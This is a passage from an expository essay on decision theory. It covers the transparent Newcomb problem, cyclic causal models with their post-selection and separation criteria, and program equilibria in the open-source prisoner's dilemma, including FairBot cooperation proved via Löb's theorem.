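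The repair is easiest to see in a *mechanised causal graph*, which has two levels of variables. The object-level variables are the familiar ones, here D, P and U. Each of them has exactly one extra parent, called its mechanism, and the value of the mechanism sets the variable's probability table, that is, the chance of each of its values given its object-level parents. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's decision rule. Write R for this rule and M for the mechanism of the prediction. The mechanism of the payoff plays no part here, so we can leave it out. The arrows are:

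- R → D, because the rule fixes how the agent responds to each sight;
- P → D, because the agent sees the box;
- R → M and M → P, because the way the predictor fills the box depends on the agent's rule;
- D → U and P → U, as before.

We can list the variables in the order R, M, P, D, U, with each one after its parents, so the graph has no cycle. The agent still responds to the box, through P → D, but the arrow D → P is gone. Because the graph is acyclic, any set of tables gives exactly one joint distribution, so we can choose how the prediction depends on the rule and how the decision depends on the prediction without checking that the two choices are compatible.

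A computer simulation needs a fixed order of events, since the program has to compute one thing before another. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) simulates a population of competing agents. Each agent gives off a signal to the predictor before choosing, and the prediction depends only on what the agent would do if it saw both boxes full.

Here are the four rules again, with the repaired predictor. The last column assumes the predictor is right 99% of the time about how the agent responds to a full box.

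| Decision rule | Result with a perfect predictor | Expected winnings at 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Always one-box | Full box, $1,000,000 | $990,000 |
| Always two-box | Empty box, $1,000 | $11,000 |
| One-box only if full | Full box, $1,000,000 | $990,010 |
| One-box only if empty | Empty box, $0 | $10,010 |

Each rule now has one outcome. The contrarian no longer makes the description false, but does badly. The predictor correctly foresees that the contrarian would two-box if it saw the box full, so it leaves the box empty, and the contrarian then takes only the empty box. The best rule is to one-box only if the box is full. It beats "always one-box" by $10 on average, because the predictor wrongly leaves the box empty 1% of the time, and the agent then gets the $1,000.

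The repair also changes what "accurate" means. If the box is empty, observers never learn what the agent would have done with a full one, so they can't check the forecast. They might even count it as the predictor's mistake when the contrarian one-boxes after seeing an empty box. A claim that the predictor has been right in 99% of past cases therefore needs more support than a record of boxes and choices, such as tests that show agents full boxes regardless of the forecast.

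The prediction can depend on the agent's rule in more than one way. Suppose a perfect predictor fills the box if and only if the agent would one-box on seeing it *empty*. The causal graph still has no cycle, but the winnings change. The agent who one-boxes only if the box is full now gets $1,000. The contrarian finds a full box, takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000, the highest possible payoff. Removing the loop from the original story can therefore produce several well-defined problems, which reward different rules.

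### Banning the rules that cause trouble

Meacham instead deals with the loop by keeping the predictor and excluding agents whose dispositions would make a correct prediction impossible, such as the contrarian. For an agent who one-boxes only if the box is full, either prediction would come true, and Meacham assumes that the predictor leaves the box empty in such cases.

The two rules that ignore what is in the box each earn the same in Meacham's version as in the repaired one: $1,000,000 for "always one-box" and $1,000 for "always two-box". "One-box only if full" earns $1,000,000 from the repaired predictor but only $1,000 from Meacham's stingy predictor, which is no more than "always two-box" earns.

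The ban was enough for Meacham to compare CDT with EDT, because followers of both always two-box here and so are allowed to play. It is less satisfactory as a general account because it excludes some agents, while the repaired predictor can face any agent. An agent who is wondering which of the four rules to adopt learns only that one of them is banned. The predictor's stinginess is also an extra assumption, and a great deal of money depends on it.

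A gentler way to exclude contrarians is to treat the absence of paradox as evidence. The essay *Time Travel, AI and Transparent Newcomb* does this for time machines. If time travel is possible and paradoxes never happen, then anything that would lead to a paradox must be less likely. By the same reasoning, if the predictor never errs, an agent who finds themselves in front of the boxes can infer that they aren't a contrarian. But this takes the predictor's perfection as given. An agent who already knows they are a contrarian should instead conclude that the predictor isn't perfect.

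### Ignoring what one has seen

If an agent facing the repaired predictor sees that the box is full, CDT tells it to take both boxes, because $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000. EDT recommends the same choice. In the ordinary problem, one-boxing is evidence that the box is full, but this agent can already see that it is.

Since both agents would two-box on seeing a full box, the predictor usually leaves the box empty. Before it does so, each agent can expect

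0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000.

If they could bind themselves in advance to one-box on seeing a full box, they could expect

0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010.

Both would therefore bind themselves if they had the chance, though for the follower of CDT the chance has to come before the prediction. An *updateless* agent acts as it would have bound itself to act, without needing to bind itself. In the graph, when the box is full, CDT picks the act d with the highest E[U | do(D = d), P = full]. Its updateless version picks the rule r with the highest E[U | do(R = r)]. The updateless version differs from CDT in two ways, by choosing a rule instead of an act and by not conditioning on what it has seen.

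MacDermott and colleagues point out that the agent must make both changes. If it chooses a rule but still conditions on seeing the full box, every rule that prescribes one-boxing when the box is full is worth $1,000,000 and every rule that prescribes two-boxing in that case is worth $1,001,000, so it takes both boxes as before. An updateless agent's rule may still prescribe different acts depending on what the agent sees in the box, as the best rule here does, but the agent doesn't use what it sees to recalculate which rule is best.

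Conditioning on a prediction can lose an agent money in other cases, such as a betting case that Meacham takes from the philosopher Frank Arntzenius. The Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether it will win the bet. An agent who follows EDT always bets on the Red Sox, because it prefers winning $2 to winning $1 if it hears "you will win", and losing $1 to losing $2 if it hears "you will lose". It can expect to lose $7 over the ten games, while an agent who ignores the announcements and always bets on the Yankees can expect to gain $7. This case also has to exclude some agents, because if the Yankees are going to win, no announcement can be true for someone who bets on the Red Sox on hearing "win" and on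 the Yankees on hearing "lose".

FDT is updateless too and, unlike CDT, it also uses a logical notion of causation, on which changing a procedure's output changes it everywhere the procedure runs. MacDermott and colleagues separate the two features by constructing updateless versions of CDT and EDT and a version of FDT that conditions on what the agent sees. In transparent Newcomb, all the updateless theories prescribe one-boxing in front of a full box and all the others prescribe two-boxing, so updatelessness is what matters here. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, where the agent sees nothing relevant before choosing, updateless CDT still prescribes defection, while FDT prescribes cooperation.

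Yudkowsky and Soares formalise FDT slightly differently, with one node for the procedure's output on seeing a full box and another for its output on seeing an empty one. The agent intervenes on whichever node matches what it sees. If it would take both boxes on seeing that the million was missing, it calculates an expected value of $990,010 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, the same figures as above. Oddly, while looking at a full box, the agent calculates the value of two-boxing by supposing that the box would probably have been empty.

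Yudkowsky and Soares admit that most people favour two-boxing here, but argue that the same people often accept the updateless answer in Parfit's hitchhiker. In that story, a driver finds someone dying in the desert and will take them to town only if she predicts that they will pay her $1,000 on arrival. Once in town, the traveller gains nothing more by paying, yet many people think they should pay. Being rescued corresponds to the full box, and paying corresponds to leaving the $1,000 behind. However, the traveller has a debt to the driver that the agent in Newcomb's problem doesn't have to the predictor, which makes the comparison less decisive. Yudkowsky and Soares partly concede this when they mention the story's "moral overtones".

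They also object that an agent who follows EDT would pay not to see the box. If the agent wore a blindfold and the predictor took this into account, the agent would face the ordinary problem, one-box and expect $990,000. Seeing the box lowers this to $11,000, so the agent would pay up to $979,000 for the blindfold. It is strange for a theory of rational choice to recommend paying to avoid true and relevant information.

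A defender of the standard theories can blame the agent's inability to bind itself rather than the theory. Meacham rejects this reply because it amounts to saying that the agent would have done well in a different situation. Meacham's alternative, "cohesive decision theory", tells agents to perform the act that belongs to the best overall strategy, judged by their initial beliefs. People object that agents should act on their current beliefs. Meacham answers that the strategy already takes current beliefs into account, since it assigns acts to states of belief, and that if the objection requires more than this, it assumes the standard theory. But Meacham acknowledges that cohesive decision theory has counterintuitive consequences, including that the agent should leave the $1,000 behind while the million is in plain view.

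### The choice of node

The mechanised graph makes transparent Newcomb well defined but doesn't settle what to do in it. Using the same graph and tables, someone who sees a full box can intervene on D and find that two-boxing is better by $1,000, or intervene on R and find that the best one-boxing rule is better by $979,010. Sjölander also adds a node for the agent's decision theory above the decision, but explicitly uses it to ask what a policy-maker should promote. An agent in front of the boxes needs a further reason to deliberate as if they were setting R.

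One reason might be that the agent can't be sure whether they are real or simulated. *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* suggests that this uncertainty would let an agent who follows EDT succeed. If the predictor works by simulating the agent in front of a full box, then an agent who sees a full box may be the simulated one, whose choice determines whether the real box gets the million. That would give even an agent who follows CDT a causal reason to one-box, provided that they care what the real agent wins. This reason wouldn't apply if the predictor worked from a brain scan without simulating anything that could wonder whether it was real.

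The arrow R → M also needs defending. If the agent already has the rule when the predictor examines them, the arrow can stand for ordinary causation, and an experimenter could test it by randomly assigning rules to people before the predictor looks. But Meacham describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor makes the prediction before the agent is born. If we make the boxes transparent in that version, the predictor can only have examined the causes of the rule, so R and M have a common cause and neither physically causes the other. Intervening on R then doesn't change what is in the box, so updateless CDT prescribes two-boxing after all.

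FDT keeps the arrow in this case by treating R as a logical fact about what a procedure outputs, and logical facts have no date. But no experiment can assign logical facts at random. Yudkowsky and Soares say that how to discover dependencies on logical facts is perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

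## Can a causal graph be allowed to have cycles?

Making the prediction depend on the agent's rule removes the loop from transparent Newcomb but changes the problem. The other option is to keep both arrows, D → P and P → D, and work out what a graph with a cycle means.

People who study feedback routinely use causal graphs with cycles. *Conditional independences and causal relations implied by sets of equations* (Blom, van Diepen and Mooij, 2020) discusses a bathtub with the tap running and the drain open. Deeper water raises the pressure at the drain, higher pressure speeds up the outflow, and a faster outflow lowers the water level. Drawn as arrows, these influences form a cycle, but nothing affects its own past, because each influence takes time. The graph leaves out time and describes the state the tub settles into, where water leaves as fast as it enters.

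So a cyclic graph can be shorthand for an ordinary process. Transparent Newcomb doesn't describe such a process, because the predictor fills the box once and the agent chooses once. The mathematics of feedback still applies, but it's less clear what the results mean.

### Equations without an order

*Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models* (Bongers, Peters and colleagues, 2016) sets out a general theory of models with cycles. A *cyclic structural causal model* has structural equations and independent random terms, like an acyclic one, but its arrows may form a circle. A *solution* satisfies all the equations at once, so the solutions of a loop are its fixed points.

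*Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (Ni, 2026) points out that a model with feedback needs extra conditions to ensure that it has exactly one solution. Suppose A and B are each 0 or 1. As with the two pairs of switches, the equations A = B and B = A have two solutions, while A = B and B = 1 − A have none. The number of solutions can also depend on chance. If A = B, and a coin toss sets B = A on tails or B = 1 − A on heads, there are two solutions after tails and none after heads.

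Some cycles cause no trouble because their equations have exactly one solution. Suppose A and B can each be 0, 1 or 2, B copies A, and A is the remainder when 2B is divided by 3. If A is 0, then B is 0, which makes A 0 as required. But if A is 1, then B is 1, which would make A 2, and if A is 2, then B is 2, which would make A 1. The only solution is therefore that both are 0.

Wolpert and Benford call a game "over-played" if some combination of the players' strategies fits no joint distribution, and "under-played" if some combination fits several. They regard both as faults in the description of the game and would ask for a better one. Bongers and colleagues instead keep the faulty models and study when solutions exist. They do this because an intervention can turn a solvable model into an unsolvable one, or the reverse, so a theory that excluded unsolvable models couldn't always represent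 interventions.

### The loop in transparent Newcomb

Suppose the predictor's table gives a 99% chance that the forecast matches the act, whichever act it is. The agent's table gives a probability α of one-boxing on seeing a full box and β on seeing an empty one. If we multiply the entries as we would in an acyclic graph, we get:

| | One-box | Two-box |
|---|---|---|
| Box full | 0.99 × α | 0.01 × (1 − α) |
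| Box empty | 0.01 × β | 0.99 × (1 − β) |

The four products add up to

1 + 0.98(α − β).

They therefore form a probability distribution only if α = β, meaning the agent is equally likely to one-box whatever it sees. They sum to 1.98 for an agent who copies the prediction and 0.02 for one who does the opposite.

Even when the products sum to 1, the table entries in a cyclic graph can differ from the conditional probabilities of the resulting distribution, which never happens in an acyclic graph. Suppose an agent tosses a fair coin whatever it sees, so that α and β are both 0.5. The products are 0.495, 0.005, 0.005 and 0.495. In this distribution the agent one-boxes 99% of the time when the box is full, although the table entry is 50%.

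The product rule is therefore different from the requirement in the earlier calculation with the odds ratio of 9,801. That calculation required the numbers to be conditional probabilities of a single joint distribution. An agent who one-boxes on 99% of full boxes and 1% of empty ones meets that requirement, but its products add up to 1.9604. The coin-tosser's products add up to 1, even though its numbers can't all be conditional probabilities of one joint distribution.

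*On the Foundations of Cycles in Bayesian Networks* (Baier, Dubslaff and colleagues, 2023) studies the stricter requirement. It shows that the conditional probability tables of a cyclic graph may fit no joint distribution, exactly one, or infinitely many. In its example, one clinical study measures how many fever patients have Covid-19, another measures how many Covid-19 patients have fever, and somebody enters both results in one graph. The cycle comes from combining two sets of conditional probabilities from different sources, not from any strange causation. Transparent Newcomb likewise combines the predictor's accuracy with the agent's habits.

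Structural equations show what the total of the products measures. One random term decides whether the predictor is right, and another decides which of the four decision rules the agent follows. If the agent ignores the box, there is one solution. If it copies the prediction, there are two solutions when the predictor is right and none when the predictor errs. For a contrarian it is the other way round. Let c be the chance that the agent is a copier and k the chance that it is a contrarian. The average number of solutions is

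(1 − c − k) × 1 + c × 0.99 × 2 + k × 0.01 × 2 = 1 + 0.98(c − k).

Copiers one-box only when the box is full, and contrarians only when it is empty, so α − β = c − k. The products therefore sum to the average number of solutions.

Very different cases can have the same average of 1 solution. An agent who tosses a coin and ignores the box always has one solution, while an agent who tosses a coin to decide whether to be a copier or a contrarian has either two or none. Both have α = β = 0.5, so their tables are the same.

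### Which variables are independent?

In an acyclic graph, two variables must be independent if every path between them is blocked. This test is called *d-separation*. Knowing a common cause or an intermediate step blocks a path, as knowing the air pressure blocks the path between the barometer and the storm. But a path through a common effect is blocked until we learn the effect, or something that the effect influences. For example, if a flat battery and an empty tank are independent, they become correlated once we know that the car won't start.

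The d-separation test can fail for cyclic graphs. Let E record whether the predictor errs, and let K record whether the agent is a copier or a contrarian. The arrows are E → P, K → D, and the loop's two arrows, P → D and D → P. Every path between E and K passes through a common effect, either P or D, so by d-separation E and K should be independent. But a copier has solutions only when the predictor is right, and a contrarian only when it errs, so E and K are perfectly correlated across the solutions. Requiring the loop to have a solution correlates them, just as learning the value of a common effect can correlate its causes. Ferradini, Gitton and Vilasini (2025), in *Cyclic functional causal models beyond unique solvability with a graph separation theorem*, use the same equations, without the story, to show how the test fails.

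D-separation can fail even in a model that has exactly one solution for every setting of the random terms. Ferradini and colleagues describe an example that Radford Neal published in 2000. The model has two loops. The first alone always has two solutions, one where a variable B is 0 and one where B is 1. The second has one solution if B is 0 and two coins match, or if B is 1 and they differ. Otherwise it has none. Together, the loops always have exactly one solution, in which B is 0 if the coins match and 1 if they differ. D-separation implies that the coins are independent given B, but if B is 0, the coins must match.

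So the equations must have exactly one solution for each part of the model, as well as for the whole. A cyclic model is *simple* if, for every subset of its variables, the equations for that subset have exactly one solution given the other variables and the random terms. Bongers, Forré, Peters and Mooij developed this idea in a 2021 version of the theory. Neal's model isn't simple, because neither of its loops has exactly one solution on its own.

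Simple models obey a more cautious test called *σ-separation*, which Forré and Mooij introduced in *Markov Properties for Graphical Models with Cycles and Latent Variables* (2017). It treats common effects as d-separation does. But knowing any other variable on a path blocks the path only if the path has an arrow from that variable to one outside its loop. In a ring W → X → Y → Z → W, for example, d-separation implies that W and Y are independent once we know X and Z. σ-separation doesn't imply this, because all the arrows stay inside the loop. Forré and Mooij prove that applying d-separation to a suitably redrawn graph gives the same answers as σ-separation.

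The extra caution matters mainly for continuous variables with nonlinear equations. Blom and colleagues report that d-separation still holds for linear or discrete models under suitable conditions.

A model is simple if its equations form a *contraction*, meaning that influences shrink as they pass through the equations. Suppose two shops set their prices by the rules x = 10 + y/2 and y = 10 + x/2. The only solution is that both charge 20. Each equation halves the difference between any two candidate prices, so going round the loop quarters it. Two different solutions would have to keep the same difference after going round the loop, so there can't be a second one. *Cyclic Counterfactuals under Shift-Scale Interventions* (2025) proves a general version of this result.

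None of this helps with transparent Newcomb. P and D have only two values each, so going once round the loop can return each value to itself (two solutions), swap the values (no solution), or lead to the same value from both starting points (one solution). In the last case, either the agent or the predictor has ignored its input. Cyclic models are well behaved when exactly one solution is guaranteed, but if the random terms are independent, that happens here only if one party *always* ignores its input. The arrow into that party then has no effect, and deleting it removes the cycle.

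### Cut, match and renormalise

Ferradini and colleagues want a rule that also covers models with several solutions, or with solutions only some of the time. They adapt a procedure from quantum information theory, and it works for any model whose variables have finitely many values, unless the model never has a solution. Applied to transparent Newcomb, it goes like this:

1. Cut the loop by removing the arrow from P to D.
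2. Show the agent a substitute, R, which is "full" or "empty" with equal probability. The agent chooses as if R were the real box, and the predictor then produces P from that choice.
3. Check whether P matches R, and record the answer in a new variable, T.
4. Keep only the runs in which they match, and divide the remaining probabilities by their total so that they add up to 1.

The cut graph has no cycle, so the ordinary product rule applies to it. The chance of a match is ½[1 + 0.98(α − β)], where the factor of ½ appears because R has the right value half the time. An experimenter could carry out this procedure, and would keep 99% of the runs with a copier but only 1% of those with a contrarian.

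The final probabilities are the four products in the table divided by their total. Ferradini and colleagues prove that these probabilities don't depend on where we cut the loop. R doesn't have to be uniform either, as long as the matching step compensates by discarding more runs with the more common value. For A = B and B = A, the rule makes every solution equally likely. If the chance of a match is zero, as with a perfect predictor and an agent who always does the opposite of what was predicted, the model is inconsistent and has no probabilities.

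They call a model *averagely uniquely solvable* if its average number of solutions is 1, and prove that the ordinary product rule works without renormalising for exactly these models. Transparent Newcomb meets this condition if and only if α = β.

They also offer a test of independence called *p-separation*, where "p" stands for post-selection, which means keeping only the runs that meet some condition. Two variables are p-separated if we can cut the graph in a way that makes them d-separated when we also treat every matching variable T as known. In the example with E and K, every cut makes T an effect of both, so they are p-connected, and the test correctly allows for their correlation. For models with finitely many values, p-separation never wrongly implies an independence, and whenever two variables are p-connected, some model on the graph makes them dependent. The test doesn't cover continuous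 variables, because two continuous quantities match exactly with probability zero.

#### What the rule does to the predictor

After renormalisation, a copier finds the box full half the time and the predictor is always right. A contrarian also finds it full half the time, but the predictor is always wrong, because only the 1% of runs in which it errs remain. The rule produces a proper distribution, but it does not preserve the 99% accuracy that the story stipulates and that the predictor's equation contains in both cases.

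Both agents win $500,500 on average, because ($1,000,000 + $1,000)/2 and ($1,001,000 + $0)/2 both equal $500,500. Always one-boxing still yields $990,000. The copier's rule was the best of the four against the repaired predictor, but here it earns little more than half as much as always one-boxing.

The procedure also changes our beliefs about agents. If half of all agents are copiers and half are contrarians, only 1% of the agents in the remaining runs are contrarians. The time-travel essay uses the same reasoning when it treats the absence of paradox as evidence that one isn't a contrarian. But an experimenter who discards 99% of the runs with contrarians hasn't learned that contrarians are rare.

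Giving the solutions equal weights also makes the probabilities depend on irrelevant details. Suppose a perfect predictor puts the million in a red or a blue bag, to match the color of the glove it expects the agent to wear, and the agent does exactly what was predicted, including wearing that glove. There are now three solutions (red, blue and empty) instead of two, so the chance of a full box rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

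Baier and colleagues open the loop in a different way, by unrolling it. The agent responds to a prediction, the predictor responds to that act, the agent responds to the new prediction, and so on without end. They take the long-run share of each outcome as its probability. These shares always exist, even if the values alternate forever.

The methods can disagree badly. Take an agent who always one-boxes on a full box and tosses a fair coin on an empty one:

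- Unrolling the loop gives a full box about 98% of the time.
- Cutting, matching and renormalising gives about 66%.
- No joint distribution has both tables as its true conditional probabilities.

Unrolling gives the right answer when an agent plays many rounds against a predictor who always forecasts a repeat of the last act, and post-selection does when an experimenter discards every run in which the prediction and the act differ. Newcomb's original story describes neither situation, so it doesn't fit the conditions under which either method is right.

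#### Loops in time

General relativity gives physicists a reason to take such rules seriously, because it allows *closed timelike curves*, paths through spacetime that lead back into their own past. *Causal Loops and Direct Self-Causation* (2025) discusses a calculation by Echeverria and colleagues in which a pool ball falls into a wormhole, comes out earlier, and knocks its younger self into the wormhole. The story is consistent, and each event in it has a cause.

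The matching step in the rule of Ferradini and colleagues resembles a 2011 physical model of closed timelike curves by Seth Lloyd and colleagues, which also relies on post-selection. Ferradini and colleagues also note a connection to Ämin Baumeler and Stefan Wolf's work on processes in which several parties act without a fixed order. A valid process of this kind must have exactly one fixed point, or one on average if chance is involved, whatever the parties do. Transparent Newcomb doesn't meet this condition, because the average number of solutions, 1 + 0.98(α − β), depends on how the agent responds to the box.

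### Intervening on a cycle

An intervention works the same way in a cyclic model as in an acyclic one. In transparent Newcomb, do(D = one-box) deletes the agent's equation, which removes the arrow P → D and breaks the loop. The remaining equations have exactly one solution for each value of the random terms, even if the original equations had two or none.

In larger models, an intervention can leave the equations with no solution. Bongers and colleagues give an example which, without its random terms, has the equations X = Y, Y = X + Z and Z = −X. The only solution is that all three are 0. If we set Z to 1, the equations become X = Y and Y = X + 1, which contradict each other. The intervention removed the equation Z = −X, which had cancelled the X in the equation for Y. If we also set Y to 1, there is a solution again.

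For this reason, *Coarsening Linear Non-Gaussian Causal Models with Cycles* (2026) excludes interventions that set a single variable inside a loop. It allows us to set all the variables in the loop together, or to nudge one of them while leaving its equation in place. Nudges can also cause trouble. *SCOUT* (2026), which presents a method for learning cyclic graphs, warns that a simple model may stop being simple when an intervention alters an equation without deleting it. Neither kind of intervention suits a decision problem, because an agent can't set the prediction along with the act, and choosing to one-box sets the act rather than nudging it.

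Effects in a cyclic model can also be surprising. If we moved the bathtub to the moon, each inch of water would press less on the drain. The water would rise until the outflow matched the inflow again. The tub would end up with deeper water but the same pressure and outflow as before, even though the graph has arrows from depth to pressure and from pressure to outflow.

If D → P is a causal arrow in transparent Newcomb, setting D changes the chance that the box is full. CDT then recommends one-boxing, as it does in the ordinary problem when backward causation is assumed.

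However, the agent can see the box, and CDT normally conditions on what the agent sees. If the agent holds "the box is full" fixed, two-boxing is better by $1,000, as before. But in this graph the contents of the box are an effect of the act, and it makes little sense to hold an effect fixed while comparing the acts that produce it, just as a doctor doesn't choose between treatments by assuming that the patient will recover.

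Bongers and colleagues use a *twin* model to answer questions about what would have happened otherwise. It has two copies of the equations, one for what happened and one for the alternative, and both copies share the same random terms. Suppose the box is full and the agent one-boxes, so the predictor was right. If we keep the random term that made the predictor right and set D to two-boxing in the second copy, the box in that copy is empty. The one-boxer's claim, "If I had taken both, the box would have been empty," is then true.

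But the one-boxer has put this result into the model by treating D → P as causal. The equation P = D holds whether the decision causes the prediction, the prediction causes the decision, or something else causes both. Blom and colleagues make the same point about a room's temperature and its thermometer reading. The match between them doesn't show which causes the other. For the ordinary Newcomb's problem, MacDermott and colleagues draw an arrow from D to P but label it non-causal. They add that an arrow from P to D wouldn't be causal either, since changing the prediction wouldn't change the decision.

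A theory of cyclic graphs can show what follows from the arrow D → P, but not whether the arrow belongs in the graph. The coin-toss test from the ordinary problem still counts against treating the arrow as causal.

Combining interventions with the post-selection rule raises a further problem. When a contrarian chooses freely, the predictor errs in every run that the rule keeps. If somebody sets the contrarian's act, D, from outside, there is no loop to match up, and the predictor errs only 1% of the time. So setting D changes how often the predictor errs, even though no arrow leads from D to the error. Ferradini and colleagues leave interventions for future work, so their rule doesn't yet give an agent a way to choose.

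### Which solution happens?

When a loop has several solutions, as it does with a perfect predictor and a copier, the equations don't determine which one occurs. (In the same way, a game can have several Nash equilibria without anything in its payoffs to select one.)

When a physical feedback process has several possible final states, its history usually determines which one occurs. Blom and colleagues mention networks of chemical reactions whose final state depends on the starting amounts, so the equations for the final state need information about the start. Transparent Newcomb has no earlier round to provide such information. Meacham instead stipulates a rule for choosing the outcome, in which a stingy predictor leaves the box empty whenever he would be right whichever forecast he made.

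Lewis thought that loops in time have the same gap. Each event in the loop is explained by the one before it, but when it comes to why the whole loop happened, Lewis wrote, "There is simply no answer." *Causal Loops and Direct Self-Causation* argues instead that a chain of events has a cause if some event causes every event in the chain. In a loop, each event causes all of the events, including itself, so the loop as a whole causes itself.

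Even if that is right, it doesn't help us choose between solutions, because either loop, with the full box or the empty one, would cause itself if it occurred.

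## How can two programs each cooperate because the other does?

The open-source prisoner's dilemma also has a loop with two possible outcomes. Suppose a player submits a program that runs the opposing program and copies its move. If both players submit this program, the first runs the second, which runs the first, and so on, so neither ever outputs a move. If a stands for "the first program cooperates" and b for "the second program cooperates", the equations a = b and b = a have two solutions, mutual cooperation and mutual defection, but the programs never reach either.

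A small random chance of cooperating without running the opponent would end the regress. Two earlier remedies don't use randomness. One compares the programs' texts, and the other searches for a proof of what the opponent will do.

### Comparing source code

Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988 each described a program that cooperates if the opponent's source code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. According to Oesterheld's *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), Ariel Rubinstein and Moshe Tennenholtz later presented the same program. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues named it CliqueBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). CliqueBot needs its own source code for the comparison, and it can contain instructions for reproducing that code.

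Two CliqueBots cooperate, and each player gets 3. CliqueBot defects against any other program, so a player who submits one gets at most 1. Tennenholtz called such a pair a *program equilibrium* because neither player can do better by submitting a different program. The pair is a Nash equilibrium of the game of choosing programs, although mutual cooperation isn't a Nash equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma itself. Two programs that always defect are also a program equilibrium, as Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*.

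CliqueBot avoids the loop because its move depends only on the opponent's text, not on what the opponent will do. This also makes it fragile. If one player adds a comment to the program or rewrites it in another language, the two versions defect against each other even though they otherwise behave identically. A player could add a list of other acceptable texts, but someone would first have to work out which programs belong on it.

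### FairBot and provability

FairBot instead looks at the opponent's behavior and cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent cooperates. Barasz and colleagues credit the first proof that two FairBots cooperate with each other to an unpublished draft by Vladimir Slepnev.

The proofs are in Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Programs and proofs are strings of symbols, and we can code any string as a number, so PA can describe them. For any sentence p, there is therefore a sentence of arithmetic, written □p and read "p is provable", meaning "some number codes a proof of p". The notation PA ⊢ p also means that PA proves p, but it is our statement about PA, while □p can appear inside PA's proofs.

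FairBot is *unexploitable*, meaning that it never cooperates with a program that defects against it. FairBot cooperates only if it finds a proof in PA that its opponent cooperates with it. If PA is *sound*, meaning that it proves only true statements, then the opponent does cooperate.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other, though this is much less obvious. To prove that the second cooperates, the first seems to need to prove that the second proves that the first cooperates, and so on, which would take an infinitely long proof. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two FairBots do, none of whom at first gave the right answer with a valid argument. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, had about 100 computer science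 graduate students and faculty discuss the question in small groups for five minutes, and around 95% predicted defection.

### Löb's theorem

The proof relies on a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955:

If PA ⊢ □p → p, then PA ⊢ p.

In words, if PA can prove that "p is provable" implies p, then PA can prove p outright.

This is surprising because "if p is provable, then p is true" seems safe to assert for every sentence p. By Löb's theorem, PA can prove it only for sentences that PA already proves. If p is "0 = 1", then □p → p amounts to the claim that PA doesn't prove 0 = 1, which means that PA is consistent. If PA could prove that claim, it would also prove 0 = 1. *Math for AI safety* (Levine 2026) notes that this special case is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

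The proof of Löb's theorem starts from a sentence ψ that says "if this sentence is provable, then p". PA can express such self-reference through its number codes, and it proves ψ ↔ (□ψ → p). The proof also uses three facts about provability. If PA proves x, it proves □x. If both x → y and x are provable, so is y. And if x is provable, then it is provable that x is provable. Assuming that PA proves □p → p, it can now prove each of these lines:

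1. □ψ → □(□ψ → p), because ψ is equivalent to □ψ → p.
2. □ψ → (□□ψ → □p), because provability carries over from the parts of an implication to its conclusion.
3. □ψ → □□ψ, by the third fact.
4. □ψ → □p, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □ψ → p, from line 4 and the assumption.
6. ψ, because line 5 is exactly what ψ says.
7. □ψ, because PA has just proved ψ.
8. p, from lines 5 and 7.

The infinite regress never starts, because ψ refers to its own provability in a single finite sentence.

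### Two FairBots

For two FairBots, the definitions give

a ↔ □b and b ↔ □a.

PA can prove both equivalences by inspecting the source code. It then proves:

1. □b → a and □a → b, from the definitions.
2. (□a ∧ □b) → (a ∧ b), by combining the two. (The symbol ∧ means "and".)
3. □(a ∧ b) → (□a ∧ □b), because a proof of "a and b" contains a proof of each.
4. □(a ∧ b) → (a ∧ b), from lines 2 and 3.
5. a ∧ b, by Löb's theorem.

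So there are proofs of a and of b. Each FairBot finds the one it is looking for, and both cooperate.

Line 4 has the form □p → p, which PA can't usually prove. PA can prove it here without assuming that its own proofs are reliable, because the programs work in such a way that a proof that both cooperate would make both cooperate.

The derivation doesn't assume that the two programs are the same. They can be written in different languages and search for proofs in different formal systems. Barasz and colleagues explain that the derivation still works if both systems can prove everything that some common system proves, and if the common system can verify this and supports Löb's theorem.

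Neither player can gain by submitting a different program. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so no program can score 5 against it by defecting alone, and the most any program can score against it is 3. Two FairBots are therefore a program equilibrium.

### Why there is only one solution

The equations a = b and b = a allow mutual defection as well as mutual cooperation. At first, a ↔ □b and b ↔ □a seem to do the same, because both equivalences are true if neither program cooperates and PA can't prove that either does.

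But the equivalences must be provable in PA as well as true, because they follow from source code that PA can represent. Substituting one into the other gives a ↔ □□a. If a were a false sentence, such as 0 = 1, PA would have to prove that □□(0 = 1) is false, which means that no proof of "PA proves a contradiction" exists. Since PA can't prove its own consistency, it can't prove this either. If a is a plainly true sentence, such as 0 = 0, PA can prove both sides and therefore the equivalence.

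This is an instance of the fixed-point theorem of provability logic. If every mention of p in φ is inside a □, then the equivalence p ↔ φ(p) has a solution, and PA proves that any two solutions are equivalent. The theorem applies to two FairBots because each program refers to the other only through a proof search. It doesn't apply to two programs that copy each other's moves, because the references in a = b and b = a are not inside a □.

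Barasz and colleagues use the theorem to show that any two *modal agents* that play each other have exactly one outcome. A modal agent is a program whose move depends only on what is provable about its opponent's moves, either against the program itself or against simpler modal agents. CliqueBot isn't one, because it can treat two opponents differently even if they always behave alike. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge had earlier proposed letting programs condition on each other's actual outputs and looking for fixed points, but there were often several or none.

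Transparent Newcomb has no such guarantee unless one party always ignores its input. Two FairBots do respond to each other, but each responds only to what is provable about the other.

### Working out the outcome level by level

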